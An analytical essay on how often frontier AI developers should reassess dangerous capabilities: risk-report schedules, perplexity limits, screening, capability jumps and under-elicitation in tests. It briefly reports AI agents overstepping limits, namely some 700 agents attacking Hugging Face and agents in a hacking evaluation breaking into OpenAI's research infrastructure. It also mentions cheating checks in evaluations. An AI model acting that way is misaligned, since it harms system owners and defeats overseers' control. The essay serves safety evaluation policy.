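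Anthropic made the largest change. Since February 2026 it has published risk reports every three to six months, and its policy no longer contains the fourfold step. Anthropic says these reports will not accompany each new release. Each one covers all models publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those in earlier reports, including, at a minimum, any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

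Two events require an analysis between reports. One is the public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analysed. The other is Anthropic finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of that finding. If it starts using a model in March and recognises the greater risk in May, the 30 days start in May.

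The schedule sets deadlines for publishing but not for testing. A report must contain the results of capability and alignment evaluations for each model in scope, but the policy doesn't require those results to be new, and Anthropic may analyse similar models together. If staff begin using a model the day after one report's coverage date, and Anthropic sees no significant increase in risk, outsiders may have to wait about seven months to read about it, though Anthropic's staff may have tested it long before. Over seven months, effective compute would rise 3.6-fold at ninefold growth a year, and 13-fold at the doubled pace.

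The stated reasons for the February rewrite have little to do with how often models are tested. Anthropic's main argument was about competitors that don't take similar precautions. GovAI describes a second argument, about incentives. Reaching a higher threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached one. Periodic reports weaken that incentive because Anthropic can describe a high risk without automatically having to pause.

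If a fourfold rise in effective compute triggers a month of testing that may lead to a pause, the staff who measure it are under pressure to find a 3.8-fold rise instead. A calendar deadline doesn't create this pressure, so in this respect the six-month limit on risk reports is better than a compute rule.

Critics have focused on the end of the pause commitment. GovAI thought that dropping it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, although an escape clause had always made the commitment conditional. One commenter on *responsible scaling policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying in conversations that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. The commenter exempted Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, from this complaint.

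GovAI viewed the new policy more favourably after studying it. It argued that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice, and it valued the risk reports for covering internal models. But it pointed out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published version. The policy requires outside review of a report only under narrow conditions.

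The triggers for assessment now leave similar discretion to the company, which judges what counts as "material", "significantly more capable" or "unexpectedly significant". In 2024, Anthropic could report a three-day delay because it had a fixed deadline. If it now took three months too long to recognise that an internal model was significantly riskier than its predecessors, outsiders would find it very hard to show that it had broken a rule. They can still check whether a risk report appears within six months, and Anthropic has promised that a third party will review roughly once a year whether it followed its main procedures. In each report, Anthropic must also say whether its decisions to deploy riskier internal models since the previous report still appear reasonable.

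Flexible triggers can catch changes that a fixed multiple of compute would have missed, such as a new browser or a well-designed round of reinforcement learning. But a company can have this flexibility and still keep a numerical rule. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, could order a comprehensive assessment that the numerical rule didn't require, but the policy gave the officer no power to cancel one that the rule did require. That seems better than the present arrangements, in which a company can also postpone a test if it judges that nothing important has changed.

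### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

Each company judges change in its own way, so outsiders can't easily compare their assessment intervals. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI's progress comes mainly from training models to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of text. Pachocki therefore proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. As a first step, Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, although they show competitors where the company stands.

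A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity, which is the same quantity as the pre-training loss, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values mean better prediction. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and more recent models below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and GPT-4 among 2.5.

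Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, without knowing which ones, and warns that current methods of auditing alignment will work less well there. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the central passage, which makes two proposals. First, by the time anyone uses such models, developers would agree on how to evaluate them and how to attack their safety cases. Second, developers would adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

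The first part resembles an early warning threshold, since developers would use a particular loss as an advance signal to prepare new tests. The second part is stricter, because a developer that reached the limit too soon would have to stop.

Perplexity is an attractive metric for deciding when to repeat an assessment. A company can calculate it throughout pre-training, and it can still show improvement after models have solved nearly all of a benchmark. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits on.

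Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A limit on loss would also push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, draws another objection from Kaplan's reply, that companies held at the limit could spend the time finding better ways to train models.

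OpenAI's models support the objection about reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. If those scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the 22-point gain equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier's usual rate of 16.6 points a year. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, found little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A company that retested only when its loss fell would have run very few tests in those years.

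Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates more generally how much of models' progress is not reflected in their loss. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. It fits a linear formula that predicts each model's capability index from its release date and the log-perplexity of its underlying pre-trained model. For models with equal perplexity, the index rose 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% of the full rate (95% interval 35 to 75%).

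On these figures, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, and a trigger based on loss alone would miss about half of what it was meant to catch. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for closed models, particularly if a cap left post-training and extra computation during use as the only ways to improve. Companies would then put more effort into both, so perplexity could miss a larger share of progress.

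Comparing models from different companies is also technically difficult, because developers divide text into tokens differently and shorter tokens are easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a total loss of 1.17 per word. If one uses 1.3 tokens per word, its loss per token is 0.90. If the other uses 1.6, its loss per token is 0.73, and it looks much closer to a limit of 0.7. Davidmanheim objects that OpenAI's proposal puts Anthropic at this disadvantage, because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word. OpenAI staff answered that the adjustment is easy and that they had not made a specific proposal. The adjustment is indeed easy, because measuring loss per character removes the difference in units. Ivanov made a correction of this kind.

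Deliberate manipulation is harder to rule out. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that occurs there, but it could be as capable as any other model. A company could look for subtler ways to raise a model's perplexity without losing much ability. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, expected this to be easy. Davidmanheim thought most other plausible metrics would be even easier to manipulate, but agreed that a limit on pre-training alone is not enough.

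These objections are weaker when perplexity is used only to trigger an assessment. A fall in loss is good evidence that a new pre-trained model needs attention, and a company that has to test when its loss falls by a set amount gains less from gaming the measure than one that has to stop. An unchanged loss is no evidence that an older model is still safe, so the company can also add separate triggers for progress in reinforcement learning and for new tools.

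Other indicators could be added to the set. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that developers report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. A rise of that size within six months is a strong reason to reassess the risks of internal use, whatever the loss curve looks like.

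### Screening before a full assessment

Frequent triggers are useful only if the company has the resources to respond to them. Companies publish few figures for the cost of a full assessment, but Anthropic has said how long one should take. Ideally, Anthropic would finish its comprehensive testing and reach a decision within about a month after a model became notably more capable.

Much of that month goes into work that a company can't fully automate. Anthropic's testers had to map the most likely paths to harm, show that their tests gave strong evidence about the skills those paths require, and check that failures came from the model and not from badly designed tests. They also had to test versions without safety training and allow for the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. A report on the findings then went to the chief executive and the Responsible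 Scaling Officer. Reviewing a finished risk report also takes time, and under the 2026 policy Anthropic asks outside reviewers for public comments within 30 days.

A month-long assessment is too slow for the early part of a large training run. In the 100-day example, a full assessment of the checkpoint from day 16 would end on day 46, when the run would have used almost three times as much computation as it had by day 16. Under a doubling rule, another test would have been due on day 32.

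Screening reduces the number of full assessments. Suppose a company produces 24 important checkpoints and updates a year, and a full assessment takes one team a month. Assessing all of them would take the team two years. If screening takes two days each and four of the 24 then need a full assessment, the team needs 48 days for screening and four months for the full assessments, or about five and a half months in all. These numbers are invented, except for the month, but screening saves a lot of time as long as most updates are minor.

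The company has to choose its screening tests carefully, because under a rule like Anthropic's, a model that passed the screen needed no further testing. Anthropic screened with automated tests in risk-relevant fields, while Google begins with general benchmarks. Tests in the dangerous fields are more likely to detect a narrow gain in virology or hacking, while general benchmarks are more likely to detect a broad improvement that will help in a field nobody thought to test. Since both kinds require few resources, a company can run both and do a full assessment if either shows a large change.

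The cut-off should be low, because an unnecessary full assessment takes a month of the testers' time, while a missed change may use up a large part of the safety buffer. A company that always compares new versions with the last fully assessed model can still catch a missed change when it screens the next version, because the comparison still includes the gain. If each screen misses an important change one time in five and the errors are independent, two in a row will both miss it one time in 25. With 24 versions a year, the second screen comes about two weeks after the first. But repeated screening with the same badly chosen tasks will probably miss the change every time, so a fixed maximum interval between full assessments is still useful.

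### Shorter intervals near the threshold

A model far below the critical threshold can safely wait longer for its next full assessment than one close to it. In 2025, if an assessment put a model barely below a threshold, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step until stronger safeguards were in place. Each comprehensive assessment also included an informal forecast of how much the results would rise before the next round because of further training and better elicitation.

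A company can calculate the longest safe wait by turning the buffer formula around:

*D = (d − zs)/g − L*,

where *d* is the measured distance to the critical threshold and the other symbols keep their meanings. The earlier example had a critical threshold of 40 hours, a doubling every four months, a response time of four months and an allowance of 0.49 doublings for measurement error. A company that had not yet begun to prepare its safeguards could wait ten months after measuring a time horizon of 2.5 hours, six months after measuring 5 hours, and three months after measuring 8.5 hours. At about 14 hours the permitted wait falls to zero, and the company has to start preparing at once, without waiting for another test.

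The longest of these waits is the most sensitive to the assumed rate of growth. If horizons began to double every two months, the ten-month wait after a result of 2.5 hours would shrink to three months. A company using this method should therefore keep screening between full assessments, and recalculate the date of the next one whenever the screening results exceed the forecast.

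## Can repeated assessment catch a sudden jump in capability?

All of these waiting times assume steady growth. A capability jump, a rise between two assessments much larger than the earlier trend predicts, breaks that assumption. Repeated assessment may still give a warning before the model crosses the critical threshold. If it doesn't, it at least limits the delay, the time during which the company has a dangerous model without knowing it. Testing more often always shortens the delay, even when it can't produce a warning.

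### Warning and delay

The earlier example had a warning threshold at a time horizon of 8.5 hours and a critical threshold at 40 hours, a buffer of 2.24 doublings. Suppose a new training method adds three doublings at once. A model at 6 hours then goes straight to 48 and crosses both thresholds. Even daily testing wouldn't give a warning, because the model is never between the two thresholds.

A model that started at 4 hours would reach 32 hours, inside the buffer, and the next assessment would trigger the warning. But with a doubling every four months, it would then be less than six weeks from the critical threshold, and the company in the example needs four months to respond. A jump can skip the warning only if it is larger than the buffer, but a smaller jump still uses up four months of response time for each extra doubling.

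Frequent tests can help more when a steep rise is spread over days or weeks of training, as many are. If a model gains three doublings in 20 days of reinforcement learning and the company tests a checkpoint every five days, the readings will be about 0.75 doublings apart, so two or three will fall inside the buffer. The company still can't build four months' worth of safeguards in the remaining days, but it can pause the run until they are ready. It loses this control after release, when an outsider may build a tool that makes the model much more capable overnight.

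If a jump comes without warning, the assessment interval determines how long it stays hidden. For a jump at a random moment and tests every *D* months, the delay is *D*/2 on average and *D* at most, or 1.5 and 3 months for quarterly tests. Two complications make the average longer:

- **Irregular intervals.** If half the gaps between tests last one month and half last five, the average gap is still three months. But a random moment falls in a long gap five times out of six, so the average delay rises to 2.2 months.
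- **Missed detections.** If each test independently misses the jump with probability *m*, the average delay grows by *D·m*/(1 − *m*). With quarterly tests and a one-in-five chance of a miss, it rises from 1.5 to 2.25 months.

After an assessment detects a jump, the company still has to respond. If it tests quarterly and takes four months to respond, a dangerous model goes without adequate safeguards for 5.5 months on average. Monthly tests cut this only to 4.5 months. A company may therefore gain more protection against jumps from a quick temporary measure, such as withdrawing a model or restricting it to vetted users, than from a third or fourth assessment each quarter.

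Many jumps, though, follow a change the company itself has made, such as starting a new kind of training or connecting a new tool, so the company can test immediately afterwards. The delay in detecting the jump then depends mostly on how long the test takes. METR runs each task in its time-horizon suite six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. These should take around a day, but restarts, repairs and checks for cheating usually extend the whole process to at least one or two weeks.

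### The dispute over emergent abilities

Since 2022, researchers have disputed how often such jumps happen. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which small models performed no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They compared five families of models, including GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA. On simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. LaMDA models showed a similar improvement only at 68 billion.

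If dangerous abilities behaved like this, a company would see no warning in its tests until the model was already dangerous. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Wei and colleagues' arithmetic tests gave no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted how many symbols GPT-3 models got wrong, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the strict score showed the smaller models doing better than chance.

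They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under just two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only when the model's top choice was correct. Finally, they made jumps appear in image models by choosing similarly strict scoring rules. Nobody had thought these models had emergent abilities.

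To see how this happens, suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and its chance of success at each step is *p*, independent of the others. It completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰. The last column of the table below gives the average number of steps it completes before its first mistake.

| Reliability per step | Completes the task | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.0 |
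| 65% | 1.3% | 1.8 |
| 80% | 11% | 3.6 |
| 90% | 35% | 5.9 |
| 95% | 60% | 7.6 |

If a task has 10 independent steps that must all succeed, raising the reliability of each step from 80% to 95% raises the success rate on the whole task from 11% to 60%. The rise is steeper for longer tasks. With 100 steps, going from 95% to 99% reliability raises the success rate from 0.6% to 37%. Yann Dubois, a researcher at OpenAI, said in an interview, *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, that progress feels sudden partly because reliability has passed the point where AI tools become useful in practice.

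This explains the jump, but the jump can still be harmful. An attacker who completes nine steps out of ten may achieve nothing, so for many dangers the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. The reply by Schaeffer and colleagues suggests that testers can often see the improvement coming if they score each step, but it is much less helpful to a company that measures only completed attacks.

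Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained language models of several sizes on the same data. Models with the same pre-training loss did about equally well on a given task, whatever their size. But on some tasks, including school mathematics problems and a broad examination of knowledge, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. On the knowledge examination, the turning point was the same with smoother scores, which can't give early warning if a model isn't yet making partial progress.

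METR's data on GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, also fit the ten-step picture poorly. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures were independent slips and it had a 50% chance on each of these tasks, it would succeed in all six runs on only about one in 64 tasks. More likely, it lacked some particular ability that the failed tasks required. A model's average over many tasks can then improve steadily while its success on any one task goes from never to always within a single generation, which is a problem for critical thresholds based on a few specific scenarios.

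### Predicting an ability before it appears

If researchers can forecast an ability, its sudden appearance needn't surprise anyone. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early success. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth. But it acknowledged that some abilities were still hard to predict. On a test called hindsight neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

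Another method uses fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on the task in question. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned small models on tasks the models couldn't yet do from a prompt. The fine-tuned models began to succeed at a smaller size than ordinary ones, and more training examples lowered that size further. By extending this pattern, the researchers could predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation as their largest model.

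Anthropic once allowed a factor of four between assessments, so the method would have covered about one interval. But the method requires examples of the task, and a company with thousands of mathematics problems may have very few complete examples of a cyberattack on a power grid. The company would also need strong security around any model it trained on such examples.

Most of these forecasts concern pre-trained models, but reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability with almost no change in loss. A company can therefore predict its next pre-trained model accurately and still be badly wrong about the agent it builds from that model.

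### How fast capabilities have grown

METR's task lengths are the longest record of how AI agents have improved. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the estimated doubling time depends strongly on the starting year. The last column shows each doubling time as annual growth.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
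| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

Some of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. With METR's previous task set, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. But both sets show faster growth in recent years. With a doubling time of 89 days, the warning threshold in the worked example would have to fall from 8.5 hours to about 5.4 hours.

Over a few months, faster growth can be hard to distinguish from a sudden jump. On 14 January 2026, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a time horizon of about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. At the time, the record was about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*,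 Cotra (2026) called the January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

An increase from 5.3 hours to 12 is 1.2 doublings, about twice what a four-month doubling time predicts for that period. If the estimate is right, the model gained roughly two extra months of progress, which fits within a buffer of 2.24 doublings. But the bottom of the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was also 5.3 hours, so METR's measurement could barely rule out zero progress.

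A broader measure of general capability shows no large jumps over the same period. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research group Epoch AI, the record rose from 144.6 to 158.6 in eight steps between Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. The largest step was 2.8 points, or about two months of progress at the usual rate. However, an average over many benchmarks can hide a jump in a single field such as virology.

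The clearest recent break is in pre-training loss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's published figures for 13 models, measured on the same sample of the company's own code. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Before that point, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Afterwards it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the speed-up ranged from about four to ten times depending on how they fitted the trend. If OpenAI had required an assessment each time loss fell by 0.02, it would have needed one about every 11 months at the old rate and about every seven weeks at the new one.

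A sudden jump in capability could mean that research has become much faster, or that several delayed improvements arrived together. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together. gw's default explanation, though not a certain one, is that OpenAI solved its scaling problems, applied the accumulated research and used computing power it already had.

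It also shows how gradual research can produce a jump between models, despite the continuity that Shah and colleagues assume. OpenAI's research may well have progressed gradually for two years, but anyone who tested only its finished models would have seen the results all at once. A company can look for such accumulated progress by combining its untested improvements in a small model before using them in a large one.

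According to Techkoll, neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's changed direction when the trend in loss did. As a possible explanation, three METR researchers suggested in a research note on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as extended reasoning. Better use of output can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes, and OpenAI's models may have differed in the balance between loss and use of output. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. The loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

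Given this mismatch, a sharp fall in loss is a reason to test soon, but it is a poor predictor of how much more capable the next model will be.

### One jump or a faster trend?

After an unexpectedly good result, a company needs to know whether the model's capability jumped once or has started growing faster. If it jumped once, the company can update its estimate of the model's capability and return to the old assessment schedule. If growth is now faster, every later interval between assessments on that schedule will be too long.

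Anthropic's models have prompted a dispute over whether capabilities jumped once or began to advance faster. In November 2026, METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in pace, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

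Others interpret the same data points differently. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that a substantial jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by a factor of about two. OpenAI did so in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic did so in late 2025. If Anthropic sped up because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, the speed-up isn't necessarily a sign that AI is accelerating its own development.

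Outsiders can't settle this with the published data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

A company with full access to its own results would also need time to tell a single jump from a faster pace. If capability usually doubles every four months and a new model is one doubling above the forecast, the expected gain over the next three months is 0.75 doublings after a single jump, or 1.5 if the pace has doubled. If each test has a standard error of 0.6 doublings, the measured gain between two tests has a standard error of about 0.85, which is larger than the 0.75 difference between the two expected gains. After six months the difference is 1.5 doublings, still less than two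 standard errors. By then, models growing at the doubled pace would have gained three doublings, more than the whole buffer in the example.

It is therefore dangerous to wait to find out whether an unexplained rise in capability is a single jump or the start of a faster pace. A company that sees such a rise would do better to assume the faster pace at once, assess the model more often, and return to the old schedule only when several later results support it. If the rise was a single jump, the company will have run some unnecessary tests.

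### Jumps that forecasts from computation can miss

Epoch AI's analysis found that AI capabilities began improving faster around the time reasoning models arrived. Within a few months, companies increased their use of reinforcement learning, and models began writing out long chains of reasoning and using more computation on each answer. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of its four measures, which was built from a benchmark called WeirdML V2. That benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on such conditions, which may be why progress there did not speed up. A company that tested only under similar restrictions could miss a change that its customers would notice immediately.

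More reinforcement learning doesn't always bring a sudden jump in capability. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonably strong arguments that models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. But progress that year was only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps, despite large increases in reinforcement learning and several very large training runs. Time horizons doubled about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024.

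Tools can change what a model can do without any training. Ordinary software changes seem to have a modest effect. When METR moved the same tasks from its own testing system to one built by AISI, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Each change is about half a doubling, well within the measurement error. A tool that supplies something the model completely lacked, such as access to a laboratory robot, could have a much larger effect.

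Running many agents at once can produce an even sharper rise. If one agent has a 0.5% chance of breaking into a system, 700 agents making independent attempts have a 97% chance that at least one succeeds. This rise wouldn't show up in the model's training computation or its score in a single-agent test, because the model itself hasn't changed.

Agents can succeed even more often by sharing their results. In the ten-step task, an agent with 80% reliability per step succeeds 11% of the time. Three such agents working separately have a 29% chance that at least one finishes. If all three attempt each step and continue from any success, the chance rises to 92%. This assumes that they can recognise a success and that a failed attempt doesn't alert the defenders, so real attacks would usually be harder.

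The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 shared a message board. On 19 July, agents in the same kind of hacking evaluation built on their peers' work to get into OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to an OpenAI report that dprkay cites. To detect such abilities before an incident, a company has to test groups of agents at least as large as those it plans to run, with the communication channels they might find.

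### Test designs that give earlier notice

The ten-step example suggests that a company could get an earlier warning by counting the steps a model completes, not just the attacks it finishes. A model completes 10% of its simulated attacks when its reliability is about 80% per step, but it completes two steps on average at about 67%. If errors per step halved every year, a rate invented for illustration, an alarm set at two steps would go off almost nine months before one set at 10% of attacks.

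At 67% reliability, the model completes the whole attack less than 2% of the time. A company that counted only complete attacks would need more than 160 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Hu, Liu and colleagues measured such rare successes in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) by letting models repeat a task until they passed. This revealed steady improvement at success rates that an ordinary test would record as zero. The method works well for short coding problems that a computer can check, but for an attack that takes an agent a day, scoring the steps is much cheaper than repeating the whole attack until it succeeds.

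*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) divided tasks related to self-replication, such as setting up a model on a new server, into milestones and recorded which ones an agent completed. When an agent failed, an expert helped by choosing the best of several actions the agent proposed. How much of this help the agent needed gave a rough idea of how far it was from succeeding alone.

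*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared probabilities of success estimated from such results with agents' real success rates. Estimates from milestones were too low on many realistic tasks, and those from expert help were worse. One reason is that agents can often finish a task without completing every planned step. Milestones can help show whether a model is getting closer to success, but a low estimate doesn't prove that the danger is distant.

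An average over milestones can also hide the step that matters most. If a model easily completes the first seven steps of a ten-step attack but always fails the eighth, its average stays at seven until it learns the eighth, and then it may suddenly finish the attack. Testers can check for this by starting some runs at the ninth step, with the first eight already done. If the model completes the last two steps, only the eighth keeps it from carrying out the whole attack.

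A test also needs tasks harder than anything current models can do. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, so it couldn't clearly distinguish a jump to 20 hours from a jump to 80. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic still rates the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction. Repeating a saturated test, even every week, would not reveal further improvement.

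Closely spaced checkpoints help most when the company doesn't know when an ability will appear. Storing them is useful even if the company can't test them all at the time. If the finished model has an unexpected ability, the company can go back and test the checkpoint from the middle of the run, then the one from the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. With 16 intervals between checkpoints, four tests are enough to find the interval that contains the change. If the ability grew over many checkpoints, more frequent testing would have detected it earlier, and the company can shorten its testing intervals for the next run. If it appeared between two neighbouring checkpoints, the company needs a larger buffer instead.

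## Why can a test read lower than a model's real ability?

Some apparent jumps in ability occur because a better prompt or a longer run brought out an ability the model already had. If a company uses the same weak prompts or the same small computing budget in every assessment, all its results will be too low. Repeating the tests won't correct this, because repetition reduces only random error.

The company in the worked example has a warning threshold of 8.5 hours and a critical threshold of 40. If its tests read one doubling too low, a model that scores 8.5 hours can really manage 17, which is only about 1.2 doublings below the critical threshold. The assessment interval and the response together take 1.75 doublings, so in the worst case the safeguards come two months late, even if the tests have no random error.

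The company would see nothing odd in its results if the error were constant, because the measured growth rate wouldn't change and its forecasts would keep coming true. If the error grows with each new model, the company also underestimates how fast horizons are growing. For example, if horizons actually doubled every four months and the error grew by half a doubling a year, the tests would show a doubling every 4.8 months.

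A low reading is most dangerous when a company argues that its model is safe because it is too weak to cause severe harm. Shah and colleagues call this argument an "inability" safety case. They warn against concluding that attackers will fail just because the company's own testers did, since attackers may put in much more effort.

### Unfinished checkpoints

A pre-training checkpoint follows instructions so poorly that it may answer a request to break into a test server with a plausible forum discussion about servers. It may also produce the right command but get the format required by the testing software wrong.

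As in the ten-step task, small mistakes add up. A checkpoint that formats 90% of its tool calls correctly will finish only 4% of tasks that need 30 correct calls in a row. If post-training raises that share to 99.5%, it will finish 86%. The model would seem to have become much better at hacking, although it had only learned to use its tools. Every checkpoint before that post-training would have the same problem, so a steady series of low scores would be weak evidence of low ability.

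A developer can avoid some of this underestimation by giving a copy of the checkpoint a short round of post-training before the test. It can also compare the checkpoint with one from the same stage of an earlier model's training. If the earlier checkpoint solved 12% of the tasks and that model, once finished, solved 40%, a new checkpoint that solves 20% will probably end up well above 40%. But this forecast is too low if the developer has since improved its post-training, as most try to do.

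### Prompts and scaffolding

The setup of a test can affect the score as much as the choice of model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites METR's 2024 finding that, on some agent tasks, elicitation affected results much more than the model version did. In a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

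*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) measured the effect of scaffolding on newer models. It gave five models 139 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Each model used three scaffolds and had three attempts at each question. In the simplest scaffold, the model alternated between reasoning and acting. In another, the same model worked as a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. In the third, the model wrote a full plan before using any tools.

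On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, compared with only 6 points for GPT-5.5. Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models in the study, gained the most from the structured scaffolds, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

The 28-point gap excludes runs that a software fault spoiled. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, so part of the gap may come from the tools. An attacker can choose both the scaffold and the tools, so the size of the total gap matters more for a risk assessment than which part of the setup caused it.

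### Too little computation

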